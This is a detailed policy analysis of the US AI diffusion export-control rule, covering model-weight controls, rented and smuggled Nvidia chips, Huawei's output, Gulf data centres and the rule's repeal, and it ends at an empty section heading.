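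Google's February 2026 threat report documents misuse of AI by government-backed groups. These groups needed neither stolen model weights nor a cluster of chips, so the diffusion rule would not have stopped them.

The rule might have helped a little indirectly. It made storing weights in Tier 2 countries harder, which encouraged developers to serve customers there over the internet from their own machines, where the safeguards Google DeepMind relies on still work.

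### Training on exported or rented chips

Lone attackers and small terrorist groups can hardly train a leading model, so the limits on chip exports were a measure against hostile states and the companies that work with them.

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them. The law firm Gibson Dunn's analysis *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) described Chinese access to rented computing power in other countries as a loophole that had troubled the drafters at BIS for several years. The rule would have narrowed it partly by making buyers and validated companies promise not to rent chips to customers from outside Tier 1 for training controlled models.

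The control on weights would also have limited what Chinese companies could gain by renting chips abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can train a model there and send only the weights to China. Under the rule, the company could still have trained the model, but if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to China, and BIS would normally have refused one.

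For this reason, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended keeping the protections for model weights. If the government weakened them, CNAS wanted export licences to require identity checks on customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model. These checks would have targeted rented chips more directly, and they resemble the banking-style checks that Shah and colleagues proposed for users of dangerous models.

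The rule was weakest on American cloud companies that did not seek validated status. Chips inside the United States need no export licence, so these companies had made no promises about them. BIS only gave them a new "red flag", its term for a warning sign that exporters should investigate. A cloud company that helped a customer from outside Tier 1 train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it, which worked only if the customer answered honestly. If the customer did plan to export the model, the company had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to apply.

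Gibson Dunn also doubted that BIS could enforce its claim over models that foreign developers trained abroad. The firm called the claim's scope "breathtaking" and thought BIS had been making such claims faster than it could enforce them. It was unclear whether foreign developers would even learn of the requirement, let alone apply to Washington for a licence to export their own models.

The rule would also have missed smaller models that pose a biological danger, a concern of both BIS and Google DeepMind. BIS's main example of what could go wrong was a model trained on chemical or biological data, but its control on weights would have missed such a model unless it was as large as a leading general one. A specialised model can be dangerous without being that large. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, from which BIS took its definition of model weights, set a reporting threshold of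 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the diffusion rule's threshold.

### Published models and the moving threshold

The rule did nothing about malicious users who download published models. BIS ended its conditions for validated companies by stating that no condition prevented anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed the rule, thought the government still needed to work on "updating export controls to account for open AI models".

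CSIS noted that the exemption could reward developers for publishing model weights. A developer in a Tier 2 country that trained a large model on American chips needed permission to send the closed weights abroad, but could avoid the requirement by publishing them. This incentive works against preventing misuse, because publication also gives the model to malicious users. CSIS doubted that many developers could have used the exemption, because most would have had to rent the chips, and a cloud company cannot check before training starts that a customer will keep a promise to publish.

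Published models also affected what the control on closed weights could achieve, because its threshold would "float upwards" with them, as *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, put it. BIS designed it this way because it expected foreign developers to keep improving and thought controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

How fast the threshold rose would have depended on how far open models were behind. Suppose that the computation behind the largest closed models grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for American developers, and that open models follow the same path *m* months later. If the largest closed model took *F* operations, matching the best open model takes

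*F* / 5^(*m*/12)

operations, and a closed model trained with less than that is exempt. The threshold cannot fall below 10²⁶. For a largest closed model of 10²⁷ operations, the results are:

| How far open models are behind | Closed models are exempt below |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 6 months | 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 3 months | 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations |

On these assumptions, the rule would have controlled each closed model roughly until open models caught up with it. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and only months behind the strongest closed ones. The rule would then have covered only the few newest models at any time, each for less than a year.

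The control would still have had some use, because a six-month head start gives companies time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a model that can find them too. The rule's limits on outgoing data used the same period, and were strictest for connections that could leak a model within six months. A thief who needed longer might have finished copying a model just as an equally good one became free to download. But BIS had justified the control partly by the permanent damage from a single leak, and a leak matters much less if a similar model will soon be public anyway.

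The calculation also assumes that open developers catch up by using more computation. They may instead find more efficient methods, and CSIS expected the scarcity of chips to push them to do so. BIS said the exemption was for closed models less powerful than the best open model, but the binding text based it on the number of operations used in training. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, along with the method it used. An American company has a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and is no better. The closed model would remain controlled because it took more operations than are now needed to match the open model, although nobody would have a reason to steal it.

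The comparison also relied on scores from widely used benchmarks, most of which do not test for dangerous abilities. Two models with the same average score could differ greatly in how much they help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind's method of testing each model for particular dangers would have dealt with this better, but it takes more work than counting operations and gives companies less certainty about which models need a licence.

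Some supporters of the rule wanted to revise this part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, generally backed the rule in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But it asked BIS to change how it defined controlled models in relation to open ones, and to account for progress in training methods and the growing importance of protecting weights.

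### The case for a conflict between Google and its laboratory

Google DeepMind believes that its security recommendations will work only if all leading developers apply them. The diffusion rule would have been a step towards that, at least in Tier 2 countries such as India and Brazil. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and any allied developer would have had to meet the same conditions to keep a controlled model there. A careful company would have had less reason to fear that a competitor could undercut it by spending less on security.

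Google asked for voluntary measures instead. But a voluntary standard binds only the companies that adopt it, and the Framework's exception for matching competitors' security could still leave security low across the industry. Shared legal requirements would have prevented this wherever they applied.

The conditions could also have affected Google. CSIS, again citing SemiAnalysis, reported that Google was considering 3 gigawatts of data centres near an energy park in Saudi Arabia, a Tier 2 country. To run its most advanced Gemini models there, Google would have had to secure the site to the rule's standard.

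The tone of Google's submission gives this reading some further support. Google complained that AI policy had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the costs of regulation. It also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. That position is compatible with the safeguards Shah and colleagues recommended, since a company can monitor users and block dangerous requests without accepting legal liability when this fails. But a developer that bears no liability has less reason to pay for such safeguards.

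### The case against a conflict

Google accepted the rule's security goals and never objected to the parts that protected weights. The government could have addressed Google's complaint about burdens by dropping the limits on where companies put their chips, while keeping every condition on guards, assessors and outgoing data. A company with 30% of its chips in well-secured Tier 2 sites is not obviously easier to steal from than one with 25%.

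Google also asked for several measures that match its laboratory's concerns. It wanted the Commerce Department to develop

- voluntary tests for major AI risks;
- guidelines on security and on how developers should scale up their models responsibly;
- research into safeguards that are hard to remove, which it called "tamper-proofing".

The last of these would matter most after a theft, when the developer's monitoring no longer works. Elsewhere in the submission, Google proposed joint research on the security of data centres and chips and on confidential computing, which encrypts data while it is in use. Shah and colleagues had hoped this kind of encryption would protect model weights.

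Google's international proposals went further than the rule in one respect, by asking the United States to work with aligned countries on common risk thresholds and "appropriate security protocols for frontier models". These protocols could cover data centres in California and London as well as those in Brazil. Google DeepMind hopes the entire field will improve its security, which would require such broad coverage. Google also proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer's own government would assess its most capable models for national security dangers and other countries would accept the result. These tests could find dangerous capabilities before people abuse them through an online service, a form of misuse the rule did almost nothing to address.

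Google argued in its submission that technical standards often keep up with technology better than thresholds written into law, which is a general reason to prefer these tools. The problems with the 10²⁶ threshold support this argument, since its value depended on what other developers published and how efficiently they trained.

### How far the texts support each reading

The two sets of documents do not directly contradict each other. Google DeepMind wants the whole field to protect its models, but its Framework doesn't ask governments to require this, through export controls or any other means. Google called the rule's burdens disproportionate, but never said that these included the security conditions. Showing a conflict would require a statement from Google against those conditions or one from Google DeepMind in favour of them, and neither has turned up in their published positions.

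The second reading therefore fits the wording better. It also fits the rule's effects, which would have served only some of the laboratory's aims. The rule would have improved security against theft at a minority of sites and made it harder for hostile states to train large models. It would have done almost nothing to prevent the misuse Google has reported, so Google gave up little in that respect by opposing it.

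The first reading is right that Google's proposals had a gap. Google DeepMind's argument about the weakest developer supports binding rules, whether or not the laboratory draws that conclusion, but Google suggested no binding replacement for the conditions that would be lost if the government withdrew the rule. Large American companies might have adopted Google's voluntary guidelines as common practice, but the guidelines would have had much less influence on foreign developers or new ones short of money.

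Google could have addressed this gap by asking the government to keep the security conditions and drop the geographical limits. IAPS took roughly that approach when it called for a simpler replacement rule that would still protect important models abroad.

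## Whether chip limits would have held back China or helped its suppliers

Google warned in March 2025 that the diffusion rule might be counterproductive, and other critics expected it to drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. Anthropic argued that weakening the rule could "permanently cede AI leadership and innovation to China". BIS never enforced the rule, so neither prediction was tested. But events in 2025 and 2026 provide indirect evidence on whether China had chips to spare, how many American chips reached Chinese companies through other countries, and whether large data centres were leaving the United States.

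### The prediction that buyers would turn to China

In January 2025, Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that the limits would push some 150 countries into closer technology ties with China. It also predicted that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would invest in supply chains that avoided American jurisdiction.

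Oracle's Glueck (2025) also argued in *America Last?* that demand from excluded countries would finance Chinese chipmakers, so the Chinese government would no longer need to subsidise them directly. Glueck accepted that Chinese technology might be inferior for now, but thought buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

Anthropic thought Chinese chips were too far behind. It compared the Ascend 910C, then the newest AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, with Nvidia's GB200. The GB200 performed 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and drew 1,200 watts, while the 910C performed 780 trillion and drew 750 watts. Nvidia's chip performed twice as many operations per watt. Anthropic also calculated that Huawei had improved its chips' efficiency by only 14% since 2019, while Nvidia had improved its chips' efficiency by 167% since 2020.

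Energy efficiency matters less to a buyer with cheap electricity, such as a Gulf state. That buyer would care more about the price of the chips and how many of them Huawei could deliver.

### Huawei's chips and output in 2026

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the 910C by the rule's measure, total processing performance (TPP). The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, and Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800.

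Epoch AI suggested a reason for this step backwards in a report on Huawei's plans. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so Huawei probably chose smaller ones to waste less silicon.

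Nvidia has kept improving its chips in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share would reach 6%.

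The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese memory companies had a record year in 2026, but none yet made high-bandwidth memory in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Epoch AI thought half of Huawei's 2026 chips used slower memory instead. About a third used smuggled memory or Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled, and Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out during the year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

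SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a more optimistic estimate of die production. It calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascend chips. But the dies are of little use without memory, which SemiAnalysis also considered the bottleneck.

Huawei's whole output for 2026 would have matched the three-year caps of about 18 Tier 2 countries. Huawei could hardly have exported that much, because Chinese developers need the chips too. Analysts expected Chinese companies to supply 90% of China's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei could probably have served a few favoured countries, but not most of Tier 2.

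Huawei was most competitive for running models. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so a country wanting to run existing models might have found Huawei an acceptable substitute. Huawei's less mature software would have made the 950DT less appealing, and Epoch AI expected only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

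### Huawei's first exports

Huawei was still at an early stage of selling AI chips abroad in late 2026. In June its cloud chief for Latin America said the company was considering using them there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described Huawei as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. On 30 November Huawei's cloud division began selling overseas customers access to clusters of Ascend 950 chips (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*), so foreign companies could rent the chips without importing them.

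Malaysia came closest to the outcome critics of the rule had predicted. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was seriously considering Huawei's hardware for a $494 million national AI project. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* called this the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. That was premature, because Malaysia had not announced a supplier and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026).

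The diffusion rule would not necessarily have forced Malaysia to choose Huawei. If Malaysia spent the entire budget on Huawei's 910C chips at $20,000 each, it would get fewer than 25,000, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. The rule would have let Malaysia import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s under licence, though other Malaysian buyers might have used up that allowance first. Malaysia was considering Huawei when no such cap applied, for a project meant to give it more control over national data.

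Huawei also planned to launch its chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026). Chen attributed the opportunity to growing demand for AI infrastructure. South Korea was a Tier 1 country, so the rule did not limit how many American chips it could buy. Some buyers evidently consider Chinese chips even when they can get American ones.

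These exports are imperfect evidence of what would have happened under the rule. Most Tier 2 countries could buy Nvidia's chips more freely in 2026 than the rule would have allowed, so more of them might have approached Huawei if the caps had applied. However, the memory shortage would have limited Huawei's deliveries either way, and many customers could have rented American chips from companies with universal validated status.

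Glueck's argument about money is more plausible over a longer period. Foreign orders could have helped pay for new Chinese memory factories, and Epoch AI already expects China's shortage to ease. It estimated that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, though, it expected Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. The evidence suggests that Chinese suppliers would not have replaced Nvidia in most of Tier 2 during the rule's first three years, but it doesn't settle whether they could have done so in the 2030s.

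### Estimates of smuggling

Anthropic defended the limits on Tier 2 mainly as a way to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of that traffic, put the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways:

- **Exports:** It added up public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that journalists and authorities had detected about a quarter of the traffic, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This method gave about 530,000.
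- **Sales in China:** It multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the amount each sold, and added an allowance for chips that never went through a seller. This method gave about 700,000.

The combined estimate was roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. This implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents out of about 22 million worldwide, or around 9%.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

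In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in one large smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But the two countries may classify or value some shipments differently, and some of the difference may be ordinary servers, which contain no AI chips.

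Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade and company data. Kondi found that chips passed through Southeast Asia and that Chinese universities had probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips. The diffusion rule would have done little more to stop chips that went straight to China, since earlier controls already covered them.

### What the caps and the small-order limit would have caught

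Anthropic described the alleged $390 million server fraud in Singapore as a scheme to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia chips. Two entries in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, worth $250 million and $140 million, are probably the same case, since they add up to the same amount. The larger entry concerns Aperia, a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

In a much larger case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the American server manufacturer Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed servers on to China. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Running that many servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

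The table sets Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions against the rule's limits. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, disputes its entry.

| Alleged case | H100-equivalents | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 | Nearly three times the cap on a Tier 2 country |
| Chips Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed | 111,000 | More than twice the cap |
| Singapore servers | 15,600 | Above the small-order limit but within the cap |
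| Deals by three brokers | 9,200 | Depends on the size of each foreign purchase |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Just above the small-order limit |
| Four smaller cases | About 1,750 in total | Each below the small-order limit |

The two largest cases make up about 90% of the total, while those below the 1,700-chip limit for small orders make up less than 1%. This suggests that the limit, which Anthropic wanted to lower, was not the main weakness. However, investigators are more likely to notice a large scheme than a small one. Smugglers would also have adapted to the rule, for instance by dividing an order among shell companies.

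For the larger shipments, the licence requirement mattered more than the cap. Exporters did not need a licence for every shipment of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand until a new rule took effect in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Under the diffusion rule, an unknown Thai company would have had to explain why it needed more computing power than it could plausibly use. Officials would have reviewed the Singapore purchases too, but with a presumption of approval because the purchases fitted within the country's cap, so a convincing false story might have been enough to get a licence.

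To hold validated status, a buyer would have had to keep proving that its chips stayed where it said they were. Such location checks might have revealed missing chips sooner than occasional inspections. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers have since become more interested in them.

The rule would have come too late to stop much of the smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers moved 159,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, but companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. If smugglers moved chips at an even rate that year, about 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China after that date. With perfect enforcement, the rule could have stopped at most roughly that many by the end of 2025. The cases show that the rule was aimed at a real and large flow, but not what share of it BIS could have prevented.

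### Megaspeed and rented chips

Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. As Grunewald explained, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

Investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed has denied smuggling.

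The US investigation of Megaspeed moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore that June. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had started its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The American case had led to no public charges or court filings by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

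The diffusion rule could have stopped Megaspeed's purchases without proof of smuggling. From May 2025, a company that wanted this many chips would have needed either licences within each host country's cap or national validated status. To get that status, it would have had to list its customers and show that it had no ties to the Chinese military. But Megaspeed had been buying chips since 2023, and the rule would not have taken back those it already had.

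Renting has become a major source of computing power for Chinese companies. In August 2026, BIS began studying how they legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power.

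Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, so the two figures allow a rough calculation. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, including 660,000 smuggled ones, and rented *R* more abroad, the combined share is

(660,000 + *R*) / (2,000,000 + *R*)

For a share between 45% and 50%, *R* is between about 440,000 and 680,000. Chinese companies may therefore have rented almost as much computing power as they smuggled. The two estimates are from different months and use different methods, so the comparison is only an order-of-magnitude one.

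The rule would have restricted this trade less directly than it would have restricted smuggling. Its conditions on renting covered training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a validated company could still have rented chips to Alibaba for running a model. The caps would have reduced how many chips local companies in Malaysia or Thailand could rent out. Chinese customers might then have turned to the foreign sites of larger cloud companies, which would have had to follow the rule's conditions on training.

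### Large data centres in the Gulf

Anthropic had predicted that AI data centres would move abroad, partly to countries whose governments could offer land, energy and money. Projects in the Gulf soon tested this prediction. In May 2025, the week the US government said it would drop the rule, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI then announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project on the campus with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia and others. It expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Nvidia also said it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

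Converting power into a number of chips allows a comparison between the rule's limits and these plans. Suppose a site uses GB200s, which draw 1,200 watts each, and needs the same amount of power again for cooling and other equipment. One gigawatt then runs about 417,000 chips, or slightly more than a million H100-equivalents.

| Part of the Abu Dhabi campus | Approximate H100-equivalents | Multiple of a Tier 2 country's cap |
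|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 210,000 | 4 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 1,050,000 | 21 |
| Full campus, 5 gigawatts | 5,300,000 | 105 |

The rule could still have allowed the first phase, because a single national validated end user could have had 270,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE by the end of 2026. The full gigawatt would have been much harder to fit under the rule. To place that much computing power in one Tier 2 country, an American company with universal status would have needed 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, about two thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Several validated companies could have shared the site if BIS had approved them all.

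Even without the rule, the government had considerable control over these projects. Exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia had required a licence since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain. If a GB300 counts as one B300 processor, each company's share was about 120,000 H100-equivalents by the rule's formula. That was more than twice the cap for one country, but far less than the campus would need.

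The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on its own territory. This promise resembles the rule's requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power in the United States, but it applied only to the UAE's projects, and the US government obtained it through negotiation.

The Gulf agreements are good evidence that companies wanted to build very large sites abroad, and that the rule would have made some of them harder to build. But they don't show that the same chips would otherwise have gone to American sites. That depends on whether the US was short of chips, as Anthropic thought, or of electricity. The announced capacity is also only planned, and may take years to come into operation.

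Figures on existing computing power neither show nor rule out a general move out of the United States. Before the rule, the United States had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to SemiAnalysis figures that CSIS cited. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* later put the US share of the world's deployed AI computing power at more than 70%, but this share counted computing power the country controls, so it would presumably include an American company's servers in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi.

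A direct test would compare where companies put new chips each year, because the existing stock changes slowly. Anthropic's warning also had a horizon of three to five years, or April 2028 to April 2030. It is too early to say the prediction failed.

Government policy may change the outcome before then. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said the government was not letting companies put data centres in other countries, because China would take them over. EconoTimes reported that he threatened "tremendous penalties" but gave no details, and had not yet briefed administration officials. If companies now build more at home, that won't show what they would have done without such threats.

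### How far Chinese models trail American ones

In November 2026, a group of US senators cited estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind America's. The same month, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Ahmed named export controls, China's still maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation as pressures on Chinese developers.

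The diffusion rule was never in force, so the gap can't measure its effect. The size of the gap also doesn't prove whether the earlier export controls on China worked. A small gap might have been smaller still without them, and a large one may exist because American developers have better methods or more money.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. The computation used to train American models grows fivefold a year, so a six-month lead corresponds to 2.2 times as much computation, and a nine-month lead to 3.3 times. But the United States controlled 70% of AI computing power, about eight times the 9% located in China.

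Several things could explain the difference. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and Chinese developers rent chips abroad. Chinese developers also distil American models, which International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) described as a new challenge to chip restrictions. More efficient training methods could also account for some of the difference. Chip limits don't stop distillation, and they give developers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods.

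The smuggling estimates give a rough idea of how much the diffusion rule might have widened the gap. If the rule had stopped all chip smuggling after 15 May 2025, China would have had about 15% less computing power at the end of that year. At the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for Chinese developers' training computation, that is a delay of less than two months, or nearly four months at the upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. Restrictions on renting and another year of enforcement in 2026 could have lengthened the delay, while Chinese purchases of other chips would have shortened it.

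The importance of a few months' lead depends on what AI can do in that time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as central to the debate over chip controls. If that process speeds up progress, a country with a short lead could extend it, as Anthropic expects. If progress stays steady, the country behind reaches the same capabilities a few months later.

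## The repeal of the rule and what replaced it

The Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. But the rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS repealed it and introduced narrower controls on rented computing power and on chips going to five countries.

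### The announcement of May 2025

The department argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Google had also complained about burdens, but not about diplomacy. Like Google, the department gave no estimate of the costs. It promised a replacement but set no date.

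On the same day BIS issued three pieces of guidance, which interpreted existing law instead of setting new limits. A policy statement (BIS, 2025) dealt with cloud companies that train AI models for customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries. A supplier might need a licence to ship chips to such a company, but only if the supplier knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few suppliers would know how a cloud company's customers planned to use their models.

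The second document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), listed eleven warning signs for exporters, including a customer with no record of buying advanced chips before October 2022 and a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for its order. BIS also advised closer checks on data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents at the rate assumed earlier for the Abu Dhabi campus. Officials would have vetted large buyers under the diffusion rule, but the guidance left most of this work to the sellers, who lose an order if they find a problem.

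The third document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerned Chinese chips. American export rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service a product they know is connected with an export violation. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed their advanced chips with American software or made them with American equipment, and so had probably needed licences. Anyone in the world who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without permission therefore risked fines or prison. The only exception was for people who obtained a chip solely to test it.

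Critics of the diffusion rule had feared that it would drive foreign buyers to Huawei. The government dropped the caps that might have done so and used the guidance to try to deter those buyers directly. Malaysia nevertheless considered Huawei's chips a year later.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

By July 2025 the department had drafted a rule to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Malay Mail (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials planned to issue it together with the formal repeal. The department issued neither the rule nor the repeal that year.

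The delay left companies unsure whether an older licence requirement still applied, as CM Trade Law (2026), a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explained. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved this requirement into another part of the regulations and made it part of the new worldwide system, which BIS then stopped enforcing. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after it stopped, BIS said the requirement still applied.

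The think tank FDD (2026) described the episode as a partial suspension of controls on sales to Chinese firms, and noted that orders from Southeast Asia had surged during it. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the guidance only clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). If BIS was right, any company that had sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence had broken the law. Nobody has established how many chips Chinese companies obtained this way, and the surge in orders coincided with a boom in data centre construction. Still, the confusion gives some support to Anthropic's request in April 2025 that the government revise the rule while enforcing it.

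The government also relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review, against Anthropic's advice. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that the change covered chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and that exporters had to identify customers' remote users in certain countries of concern.

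In March 2026 the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a draft of a broader replacement, which would have required licences even for exports to close allies. The conditions became stricter with the size of the installation:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** an exemption was possible if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to keep them from joining a larger cluster.
- **Up to 100,000 chips:** foreign companies needed assurances from their government to Washington.
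- **Up to 200,000 chips:** American export officials might also visit the site.
- **200,000 chips or more:** the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware reported that the draft counted Nvidia's GB300 chips. By the conversion used earlier for the Gulf licences, 200,000 of these equal nearly 690,000 H100s. That is more than twice what a national validated end user could have had in one country in 2027. The draft was therefore looser than the diffusion rule for very large sites in Tier 2 countries, but it was stricter for buyers in Tier 1 countries such as Germany or Japan.

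Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help prevent diversion. But he thought its worldwide licences were too broad and suspected the administration wanted them as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to build on its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had promised to invest in the United States.

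The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after a government website first listed it for review. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI leadership with national security.

### The formal repeal

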